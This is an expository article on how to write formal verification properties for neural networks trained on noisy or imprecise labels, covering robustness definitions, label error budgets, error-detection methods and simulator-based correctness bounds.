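# Specifying verification properties for neural networks trained on noisy, imprecise labels

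## What verification checks, and what noisy labels leave undecided

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. It descends from program verification, in which computer scientists prove that software behaves as intended on every possible input. A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a stated region, usually infinitely many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this broader coverage as the reason for verifying networks in cars, avionics and medical diagnosis. However, a proof needs an exact statement to prove.

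Researchers call that statement a specification, or a property. It requires that for every input in a given set, the network's output lies in a given set. For a network trained on examples, the obvious source of a property is the labels, the answers recorded for the inputs in a dataset, but these may differ from the true answers. Where labels are partly wrong, ambiguous or coarse, nobody has an exact account of what the network should do, so whoever runs the verification has to choose a property on imperfect evidence.

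### A network, a property and three possible answers

A trained network is a fixed function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. For an image classifier the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score per class; the class with the highest score is the prediction. In between sit layers, each of which multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, z). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from about the smallest case there is:

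f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

Suppose this network's input x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and the system reports "obstacle" when the output exceeds 2 and "clear" otherwise.

A property joins a precondition P on the input to a postcondition Q on the output:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

An example property for the small network is "if x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the output is at most 2". The function rises with x, so its largest value on that range is f(0.4) = 1.8, and the property holds. If the limit were 1.7 instead, the property would fail, and x = 0.4 would be a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition.

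That shortcut isn't available for networks with millions of weights, and a verifier may end without a proof or a counterexample. Many verifiers replace the exact set of possible outputs with an over-approximation, a set that contains all of those outputs and possibly others, because it is easier to compute with. The property with limit 2 is true, but suppose such a verifier can establish only that the output stays below 2.1. That bound doesn't prove the property, and no counterexample exists, so the verifier returns "unknown". *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) contrasts these bounding methods with exact ones, which find either a proof or a genuine counterexample if given enough time.

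A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. (*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly stricter definition of completeness, under which the verifier must never return "unknown" and must report a violation only where one exists.) The guarantee depends on soundness, since incompleteness only leaves some true properties unproved. The field's annual competition therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. In 2025, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150 points, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A verifier that is sound in theory can still be unsound when implemented. *Stress-Testing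 Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

### Local robustness, and the one term that is not arithmetic

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness: the predicted class does not change within a given distance of a given input. Written out for an input x₀, a class c and a radius ε, it reads

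for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c

where f_j(x) is the score for class j. The set of inputs within the radius is the neighbourhood of x₀. The bars stand for a distance, and the common choice for images is the largest change in any single coordinate. Under that choice the neighbourhood of a photograph contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. One image benchmark in the 2025 competition set ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

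Given the network, everything in this formula is arithmetic except c, which researchers choose in two ways. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) set c to whatever class the network predicts at x₀. This involves no label, and a proof shows that the prediction is stable, whether or not it is right. Liu and colleagues instead use the "desired label", and Troxell and colleagues the "correct class". Under that reading, the formula also includes a claim about what x₀ really is. The two versions are the same wherever the network's prediction at x₀ matches the label. The difference matters a great deal when labels are noisy, but much writing on robustness switches between the two versions without comment.

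### Why a learned network comes without a specification

For ordinary software, the specification can exist before the program does. Alan Turing was able to prove in 1949 that a short routine computes the factorial of its input because mathematics already defines the factorial. Albarghouthi contrasts this with recognising cats in images, a task people train networks to do because nobody can define it mathematically.

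The difficulty of writing a specification comes from the task and has little to do with neural networks as such. A network that learns to sort lists can use the same specification as any other sorting program. But for tasks that mimic human perception, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, judge a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. This rule is clear when stated about roads, but as a precondition on pixels it would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Writing that precondition would amount to building a stop-sign detector. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the general point that a full specification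 would map each input to the set of true answers possible for it. Nobody can compute that mapping from the input alone, which is why a network is used to approximate it.

One way around this is to specify the whole system instead of the network. Seshia and colleagues do so for an automatic emergency brake, requiring that whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceed a fixed minimum. This rule is precise, but it constrains the car, and turning it into a condition on the camera network requires knowing which images show an obstacle, which the labels were supposed to provide. Seshia and colleagues derived conditions on a network's inputs from such system-level rules, but they say these conditions guide the search for counterexamples and do not amount to a specification for the network itself.

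In practice, the training examples stand in for the specification. The ideal property would cover every input the network will meet in use, but nobody can define that set exactly. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the most common substitute is a collection of small regions, one around each training input. Within each region, the property requires the network to give the label of the example at the centre. Geng and colleagues call this "data as specification". It is convenient because it needs no knowledge of the task beyond the dataset, which partly explains why, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes, verification research has stayed centred on local robustness.

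The regions around labelled examples cover very little. Geng and colleagues show this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They take a test image of a 1 and find the training image closest to it. The network classifies an altered copy of that training image as an 8, although the copy is only 0.2 away on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Any region around the training image on which the network is provably right must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and the test image is much further away. In their experiments, neighbourhoods of training images covered none of the test images. Other kinds of property cover more inputs, but neighbourhoods of labelled examples remain the default, and each relies on the label at its centre being correct.

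### Four ways a label can be wrong

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, with the kinds of error that measurements have. In their model, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is an error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is a passing lapse. Asking the same person again averages out the lapses, and asking different people averages out their tendencies, provided those tendencies differ. Neither removes β_j, which every annotator shares.

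*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of trouble with labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Someone writing a property mainly needs to know how the true answer relates to the recorded one, and that relation can take four forms.

When a label is wrong because of a random mistake, the input still has one true answer, and the label differs from it for no consistent reason. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next. A property based on the wrong label requires a wrong output, but such errors affect only scattered inputs, and rechecking the labels would usually catch them.

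Real ambiguity is different because more than one answer is defensible. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts about the data used in automated driving. One described uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. The guidelines did not settle the question, and annotators disagreed. A property that accepts only one of the two answers makes an arbitrary choice a requirement.

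Systematic bias produces consistent errors. Another expert in the same study recalled whole subsets of a dataset, such as red cars, being labeled wrongly, possibly because supervisors had read the instructions differently. Majority voting doesn't protect against this because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, annotators can all misread the concept in the same way. Bias is also the labeling fault that verification is most likely to miss. A network tends not to learn a single stray label, so a property built on that label will often fail and draw attention to the example. But a network does learn a consistent error, so its outputs match the faulty property and the proof may succeed.

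The remaining fault is coarse or inexact measurement, where the label is close to the true value but not equal to it. Annotators mark objects in road scenes by drawing boxes around them, and a perception expert at a data-annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that some clients insist on a 10-pixel margin. Even when annotators meet that requirement, the true position of a box edge recorded at column 200 may be anywhere from column 190 to 210. A property that requires the network to output exactly 200 is therefore stricter than the label's precision justifies.

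These faults need different repairs, and each repair requires a label error model, which is a stated assumption about how far, how often or in what direction the labels may differ from the truth.

### Where labels enter, and what reaches the verifier

In a verification project, engineers use labels to train the network, to write the property, and to score or calibrate the result. A labeling error causes different problems in each of these uses.

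Labels affect a network's weights during training. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and a proof about them holds regardless of the data that produced them. Mislabelled training data can still produce a worse network, with fewer desirable properties.

The property turns each label into a requirement, so a wrong label produces a wrong requirement. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues give a specification for digit images that loads a list of images and a list of labels. For each position i, it requires the network to assign label i to every valid image within ε of image i.

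Labels determine which proofs count as successes when a network is scored. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction matches the label and is proved stable. If a test image is mislabelled, a correct and provably stable prediction therefore counts as a failure, and a provably stable error counts as a success if it matches the label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets. Label errors also affect calibration, in which engineers use labelled data kept out of training to set a threshold or estimate an error rate. Errors in scoring or calibration do not invalidate any individual proof, but they distort the summary of the results.

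The same annotators, following the same guidelines, often supply the labels used to train the network, write the property, and test the network, so errors repeat across all three. If the guidelines led everyone to mislabel red cars, the network learns the error, the property requires it, and it counts as correct on the test set.

The verifier cannot detect this. In the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a tool receives a network file, a property file and a time limit. The property file represents the label only as the index of the score that has to be largest, and doesn't record who chose the label or how sure they were.

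In the small network from the beginning, readings within 0.1 of x₀ = 0.3 produce outputs from 1.4 to 1.8. These are all below 2, so the system reports "clear" for every reading from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose that an obstacle was present, but the annotator overlooked it and recorded "clear". The property "every reading within 0.1 of 0.3 yields the recorded class" is true, and a sound verifier can prove it, but the proof establishes that the system misses the obstacle at every reading in that range. Correcting the label to "obstacle" without changing the network makes the property false, with 0.3 itself as a counterexample. If c comes from the network's own prediction instead, the proof succeeds under either label and leaves open whether "clear" is the right answer.

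## Estimating how wrong the labels are

A label error model needs numbers, such as how many labels may be wrong or how far a measurement may be off. The most direct way to estimate them is to relabel some of the items and count the disagreements. A proof then needs a limit that the true error is unlikely to exceed, which is higher than the error rate in the sample.

### From a checked sample to a budget of wrong labels

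Suppose a team draws 500 of its 50,000 training labels at random. Experts relabel those items without seeing the recorded labels, and 10 of the recorded labels turn out to be wrong. This gives an estimated error rate of 2%, or 1,000 wrong labels in the whole set. But the team may have drawn an unusually clean sample. If the true rate were 3%, more than one in ten random samples of this size would still contain 10 or fewer errors.

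The team therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate that the sample does not rule out. For 95% confidence, the exact bound is the rate p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to 10) C(500, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of finding ten errors or fewer in 500 labels when the true rate is p. The solution is 3.37%, so the team can assume that at most k = 1,685 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. This k is called a budget. In at least 95% of random samples, the procedure gives a budget no smaller than the actual number of wrong labels, and any proof that uses the budget depends on the team's sample being one of these. A larger sample gives a tighter bound. With 100 errors in 5,000 labels, the observed rate is still 2%, but the bound falls to about 2.36% and the budget to roughly 1,180. Even a sample of 500 with no errors would leave a bound of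 0.6%, or about 300 labels.

This calculation is valid only if the sample is random and the team fixes its size in advance. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one AI system answered confidently and got marked wrong. Checking these questions finds errors efficiently, but the error rate of the whole set remains unknown because they are not a random sample.

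Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* that an auditor who keeps checking labels until the result looks good can't use the formula above. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at once with the stated confidence, so the auditor may stop at any time. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, an existing method of this kind needed a median of 4,021 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. Their method needed 814 when it drew records at random, and 603 when it drew more from the groups with the least certain labels.

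The bound covers only sampling error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an audit in which annotators reviewed every document in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. An earlier study by Larson and others had checked 16,000 of the training documents and estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong. The comparable figure for the training data in the full audit was 8.97%. The difference is about twice the sampling error, possibly because people who review a whole category notice more borderline cases than people who review a sample.

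### What more annotators can fix

The example with 500 labels assumed the experts were right, but experts also make mistakes. The usual remedy is to have several people label each item and take the most common answer. If their mistakes are independent, the error falls quickly as more people are added. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a result that, under certain conditions, the error of the combined label falls exponentially with the number of annotators.

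Real annotators are not fully independent. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its re-annotated version CIFAR-10N has three new labels for every training image. Each set of labels is about 82% accurate, according to *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023). A vote among three people can go wrong only if at least two of them err, so independent mistakes would leave at most

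3 × 0.176² × 0.824 + 0.176³ ≈ 8.2%

of the combined labels wrong. The actual figure is 9.03%, as *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports. The excess is small here, but it is what one would expect if some images mislead everybody, which is the shared error β_j in Chew and colleagues' model.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If γ is the correlation between voters, then n of them are worth only

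n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.1, 50 annotators are worth about 8.5, and no number of annotators is worth more than 10. On items where each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote stays wrong however many people take part.

Votes are also weaker evidence when an item has several correct labels. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that with up to ℓ correct labels, a wrong label can win with as little as 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes. If two labels are correct, for example, 50 votes could split into 18 for a wrong label and 16 for each correct one.

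AI models that replace human labelers can also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with both human and AI judges, therefore treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias.

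Shared mistakes are worse for the budget than random ones because they lower the estimate. If the experts misread an item in the same way as the original annotator, the check counts the label as correct. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, corrected for missed errors in an audit of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. In part of the benchmark, one annotator who could not see the labels judged 41% of them wrong, and the correction raised this to 57%. In the example with 500 labels, if the experts catch only 80% of real errors, the bound becomes 3.37% / 0.8, or about 4.2%, and the budget rises from 1,685 to about 2,106.

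Hiding the recorded label helps, since people tend to accept an answer they are shown. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this bias by collecting some labels with a proposed class and some without. The bias was clear in some of their datasets and weak or absent in another.

### Searching for errors with a classifier

Checking labels by hand is slow, so many teams let a classifier pick out the suspicious ones. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in a paper of the same name. It works as follows:

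1. Train a classifier on part of the data and record its predicted probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average probability of class j among items with the label j.
3. Count an item with the label i as truly belonging to class j if its probability for j reaches t_j. If several classes qualify, choose the one with the highest probability.
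4. Rescale the counts to match the number of labels in each class. The result estimates how often each recorded label occurs with each true label.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for cats. If an image labelled "dog" gets a probability of 0.8 for cat and 0.15 for dog, the method counts it as a mislabelled cat. The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular image.

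*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* combined this method with human checks on ten test sets. Five crowd workers checked each suspicious item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three confirmed it. For two very large datasets, workers checked only a random sample of the suspicious items. On average, 51% of the suspicious labels were wrong. The resulting error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches.

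These rates are lower bounds, because the crowd workers reviewed only the items that the method flagged. In a follow-up on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images and found that 16% were mislabelled. This raised the estimated error rate for the ImageNet validation set from 6% to nearly 20%. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as unflagged ones, but 89% of the images were unflagged, so most of the errors were among them.

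Confident learning does worst on consistent errors. In the RVL-CDIP documents, mistakes follow the same pattern throughout the data, so a classifier learns the pattern and becomes confident in the wrong labels. Larson and Leach concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that even on CIFAR-10, the errors the method finds do not match those that people recognise. Confident learning is therefore useful for finding labels to repair, but it is a poor basis for an error budget. A team that wants both can check every suspicious label, which gives a count of the errors among them, and check a random sample of the rest, which gives a confidence bound on the errors there.

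### Measured rates, and what counts as an error

Several groups have checked labels by hand without using a classifier to choose which ones to check. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR-10H by asking 2,571 people to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, collecting about 51 answers per image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set. Penquitt and colleagues had experts search road scenes and everyday photographs for objects the original annotators missed.

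| Dataset | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | About 51 people per image (Peterson and colleagues); comparison by Guo | Most common answer differs from the label on 0.8% of images |
| ImageNet validation set | Trained annotators, all 50,000 images (Volkov and colleagues) | About 12% of labels wrong |
| RVL-CDIP | Seven student annotators, all 400,000 documents (Larson and Leach) | 10.5% of labels wrong |
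| Cityscapes | Experts, 500 images (Penquitt and colleagues) | 11.1% of objects missing (± 0.6) |
| COCO | Experts, 600 images | 13.1% missing (± 1.0) |
| Pascal VOC | Experts, 600 images | 18.6% missing (± 1.7) |
| KITTI | Experts, 600 images | 41.5% missing (± 1.3) |

The low rate for CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to other projects. *CROWDLAB* (2022) notes that CIFAR-10 images are unusually easy to label and that few projects can afford 50 annotators per item.

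Much of the remaining spread comes from different definitions of an error. Estimates for ImageNet include 6%, 12% and nearly 20%. The highest also counts images whose recorded label is right but which another label fits too. Without those images, the same expert review implies a rate of roughly 9%, much closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found. The gap is wider for KITTI, where the missing objects amount to 57.4% of the original annotations if every visible object counts, including those in regions that the original annotators marked as "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to annotators, the figure is 2.4%. A rate for large, clear objects suits a property about a car reacting to nearby pedestrians, while a property about distant traffic needs the higher rate.

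Different kinds of label error also call for different assumptions. In RVL-CDIP, 3.8% of documents belong to a category other than their label, 1.5% fit two or more categories, and 5.2% fit none of the 16. For that last group, a property that requires any of the 16 categories is wrong however much slack it allows.

### Stating the assumption precisely

A label error model can take five forms, and they can be combined.

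A **confusion matrix** gives the probability T_ij that an item of true class j receives the label i. It shows which classes are mistaken for which, and this can matter more than the number of mistakes. Of the documents labeled "letter" that Larson and Leach corrected, 84% were memos. However, if every entry is above zero, any set of true labels is possible, so the matrix supports probabilistic claims but not a guarantee for every case.

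A **budget** caps the number of wrong labels at k without specifying which ones are wrong. An **interval** places the true value between y_i + δ_i^l and y_i + δ_i^u, where y_i is the recorded value. For the box edges with a 10-pixel margin, δ_i^l is −10 and δ_i^u is +10. A **set of admissible labels** contains the answers that may be true for one item. Such sets can come from repeated labelling. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) shows that people's disagreements about CIFAR-10H images are mostly between related classes, such as deer and horse. A **condition** φ restricts which items may have wrong labels.

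Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, combine a budget, intervals and a condition in one definition. For a dataset with inputs x_i and recorded labels y_i, the model M(k, Δ, φ) contains every alternative list of labels y′ for which

- y′_i differs from y_i for at most k items, and
- wherever they differ, φ(x_i) is true and δ_i^l ≤ y′_i − y_i ≤ δ_i^u.

Δ is the list of all the intervals. The authors use it to ask which predictions would stay the same whichever values in those intervals were the true ones.

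One of their examples is a salary dataset in which women may be underpaid by up to $10,000. Any number of labels may be wrong, so k = n, the size of the dataset. Every interval is [0, 10,000], and φ(x) is true only for women. Another example is a spam filter, with normal mail labeled −1 and spam labeled 1. Manual inspection of a small part of the data suggests that up to 2% of the labels are wrong, so k = 0.02n. The interval is [0, 2] for normal mail and [−2, 0] for spam, which allows each label to flip, and φ is always true. If that 2% came from 10 errors in 500 emails, the calculation above would give k = 0.0337n instead.

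A budget limits how many labels can be wrong in total, but it constrains any single label very little. With k = 1,685 and no further condition, any label may be wrong, so every answer remains admissible for every item. A budget is useful for reasoning about training or about totals, but a property for one input needs an interval or a set of admissible labels for that input.

### Errors cluster

The average error rate can be far from the rate among the items that matter most. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and looked at the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those whose labels the new annotations clearly confirmed or contradicted, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% overall. These images make up less than 4% of the set but have about a fifth of its wrong labels. An engineer who picks difficult images as test cases for verification will therefore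 pick many with wrong labels. Error rates also vary widely between categories. In RVL-CDIP, the rate is 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

An error budget for the whole dataset stays valid when the wrong labels are clustered, because it allows them to be anywhere. But the average error rate may not hold within a subgroup, and a random sample may include too few of the subgroup's items to check. If a rare class makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 500 contains about five of its items. Finding no errors in those five gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the class's error rate, which is almost no information.

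The remedy is to sample each class separately and give each its own budget, with φ selecting the class. This requires more checks, and each bound needs a higher confidence level, because sixteen separate bounds at 95% would often include at least one that is false. Computing each at about 99.7% is enough for all sixteen to hold together with 95% confidence.

### When no measurement can settle the model

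In the salary example, every label may accurately record what the company paid. The error is the gap between what people earn and what they should earn, which relabelling cannot measure. Meyer and colleagues point out that the same pay gap can also be described as men being overpaid by up to $10,000. In that case, φ selects men and the intervals become [−10,000, 0].

The two models imply different correct outputs. Take a woman earning $60,000 and a man in the same position earning $70,000. If women are underpaid, any salary from $60,000 to $70,000 is admissible for the woman. If men are overpaid, only $60,000 is. A network that predicts $68,000 for her therefore satisfies a property based on the first model and violates one based on the second. Meyer and colleagues recommend choosing between the models together with subject experts, and accept that the choice will be a value judgement whoever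 makes it.

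## Choosing properties that do not rest on single labels

In the salary example, the data cannot show whether the woman should earn $60,000 or $70,000. An engineer can still require the network to predict the same salary for her as for a man whose other details match hers. That requirement doesn't depend on any recorded salary, so no labeling error can make it wrong. Other properties share this advantage because they compare a network's outputs with one another or take the right answer from a source other than the annotators, such as an expert's rule or a simulated world.

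### Comparing a network with itself

Researchers call the salary requirement dependency fairness. Xie, Kersting and Neider write it in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* as

for all x, x′: (x_i ≠ x′_i and x_j = x′_j for every j ≠ i) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and i is the position of a sensitive feature such as sex. A counterexample is a pair of people who differ only in that feature but get different predictions. A network trained on the biased salaries will probably violate this property, so a verifier can expose a bias that came from the labels. But the property does not constrain the level of pay. A network that predicts $60,000, $70,000 or $10 for both people satisfies it. The bias can also enter through other inputs. If the company gave women junior job titles for the same work, the network may predict too little for everyone with such a title,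 and the property does not detect this because it only compares people with the same title.

Monotonicity also compares pairs of inputs, but it fixes a direction:

for all x, x′: (x_i ≤ x′_i and x_j = x′_j for every j ≠ i) ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A monotonicity property might require that predicted salary not fall as years of experience rise. Someone who knows the field has to choose the direction, and a mistake makes the whole property wrong. For example, requiring predicted medical risk to rise with blood pressure would be wrong, because very low blood pressure is also dangerous. Even with the right direction, the property constrains the network only loosely, since a network that understates every salary by $10,000 can still satisfy it.

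Local robustness can use the network's own prediction at x₀ as the required class, which removes the label but still ties the property to one chosen input. Global robustness drops the chosen input. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, define it as

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ the predicted class is the same for x and x′

The property that a network assigns the same class to any two nearby images x and x′ has been called intractable to verify. It is also too strong if x and x′ range over all possible images. Small steps lead from any image to any other, and the class would have to stay the same at every step, so only a network that always predicts one class satisfies the property. A more useful version applies only where the network's confidence at x exceeds a chosen level. Cordeiro and colleagues call this confidence-based robustness. It allows unstable predictions close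 to the boundary between two classes, which suits ambiguous data because images with two defensible labels should lie near such a boundary. However, a network that is rarely confident satisfies this version almost automatically, because the property then applies to few images.

### Rival definitions of robustness

Robustness has several definitions, and some of them depend on the label. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four, each of which sets a requirement for every input x within ε of a chosen input x₀ with label y.

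| Definition | Requirement | Uses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The highest score in f(x) belongs to y | Yes |
| Strong classification robustness | f_y(x) > η, where f_y(x) is the probability the network gives to y | Yes |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | No |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ | No |

Lipschitz robustness limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The network max(0, 2x + 1) satisfies it with L = 2, since its output never changes more than twice as fast as its input. At x = 0.3 the output is 1.6, so for any input within 0.1 of 0.3, the output must stay between 1.4 and 1.8.

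A limit on how fast a network's scores change can prove that its predicted class is stable. Suppose the highest score leads every other score by m, and no score changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. After the input moves a distance d, the leading score may have fallen by L · d and a rival may have risen by as much. The class therefore cannot change while d is less than m / (2L). With a lead of 3 and L = 10, the prediction is stable, regardless of the input's label, up to a distance of 0.15.

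Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = L · ε. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can then be as probable as y. But neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other, and they can give opposite results for uncertain images. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a slight change to the image lowers this to 49% and the prediction flips to 9, classification robustness is violated, although the probability has hardly changed. If the slight change instead raises the probability to 91%, classification robustness holds because the class stays the same, although the network's confidence has risen far too much. With a suitable δ, standard robustness sensibly holds in the first case and is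 violated in the second.

Properties based on labels can also contradict each other. Suppose two almost identical images have the labels 7 and 9, perhaps because an annotator mislabelled one. If their neighbourhoods overlap, classification robustness requires any image in the overlap to be classified as both a 7 and a 9, which no network can do. Standard robustness never produces this conflict, because it compares each output only with the network's own output at x₀. For this reason, Casadio and colleagues advise against both definitions that use the label. They also note that a training penalty that compares outputs with the label increases when the network is wrong as well as when it is unstable. With noisy labels, the penalty may even increase when the network is right.

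The choice of robustness definition can change the result completely. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and on German traffic signs, then checked every definition except strong classification robustness on 200 test images with a radius of 0.1. With ordinary training, classification robustness held for at most 1.5% of images. Networks trained with a Lipschitz penalty satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the signs, but classification robustness on only 34% and 4.5%. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image.

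The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the experiment set δ to 10 on a score scale from −100 to 100. When two classes have similar scores, the prediction can flip without violating the property. A team that reports standard robustness should therefore choose δ small enough to be meaningful for the output's intended use. Choosing L is even harder, because few people could say how much a classifier's probabilities should change per unit of pixel distance.

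### Consistent and wrong

A network that outputs "clear" for every input satisfies all the properties that compare a network's outputs with each other. Its output doesn't depend on sex and never falls as any input rises, and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Real networks fail in less extreme ways, but one that has learned to misclassify red cars may still be as stable on them as on anything else.

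Comparing a network's outputs with one another tests for instability and unwanted dependence, and labels cannot corrupt the test. A property can test whether the outputs are correct only if there is a source of correct answers.

### Rules and simulated worlds

When each input has a known meaning, such as a distance or a speed, experts can write rules for what the network should output, as engineers did for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. One of their rules forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such rules do not depend on the labels, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to write down. Nobody can write comparable rules about individual pixels.

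For images, a simulator can provide the missing meaning. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard start from a set of states of the world, S. A function g gives the set of images g(s) that a camera could record in the state s, and a function λ gives the true answer λ(s). The possible true answers for an image x are

f̂(x) = {λ(s) : s is in S and x is in g(s)}

and the network's error on that image is

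e(x) = the largest |f(x) − y| over all y in f̂(x)

If two states could produce the same image, the error is the distance from the network's output to the further of the two answers. The true answer comes from the state that produced the image, so no annotator is involved.

There are infinitely many states, so their method, called Tiler, works on small groups of them:

1. Divide S into cells S_i that together cover all of it.
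2. For each cell, find an interval [l_i, u_i] that contains the true answer for every state in the cell.
3. Find a box B_i, meaning a range of values for each pixel, that contains every image the camera could record from the cell.
4. Use a verifier to find an interval [l′_i, u′_i] that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Compute the error bound e_i = max(u′_i − l_i, u_i − l′_i).

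For example, suppose the network estimates a camera's sideways offset from the middle of a road. In one cell the true offset lies between 10.0 and 10.1, and the verifier shows that the output lies between 9.8 and 10.6. The network can overestimate by at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and underestimate by at most 10.1 − 9.8 = 0.3, so the error bound for the cell is 0.6. The largest bound over all cells holds for the whole simulated world, provided that the cells cover every state, the boxes contain every image and the verifier is sound. A box larger than necessary loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

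Yang and Rinard tried this on a simulated straight road with a line down the middle and one along each side. The camera's height was fixed, its offset ranged from −40 to 40 units of roughly 5 centimetres each, and its angle ranged from −60° to 60°. They trained a network to estimate the offset and angle, using 130,000 simulated images of 32 by 32 pixels. They then divided the range of offsets and angles into 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1°. For each cell, they worked out which part of the road each pixel could show as the camera moved within the cell, which gave that pixel's range of brightness for the box. The verifier then had to find the highest and lowest value of each output, which made four problems per cell. Solving them for all the cells took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

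The results were as follows:

| Quantity | Proved limit on the error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) | 9.12 units |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The true worst error lies between the two figures in each row, so the proof overstates it by at most 39% for the offset and 75% for the angle. Most states have much smaller errors than the worst one. Across 99% of the state space, the proved bound on the offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. The map of bounds also shows where the network is weak, which a single overall limit would not.

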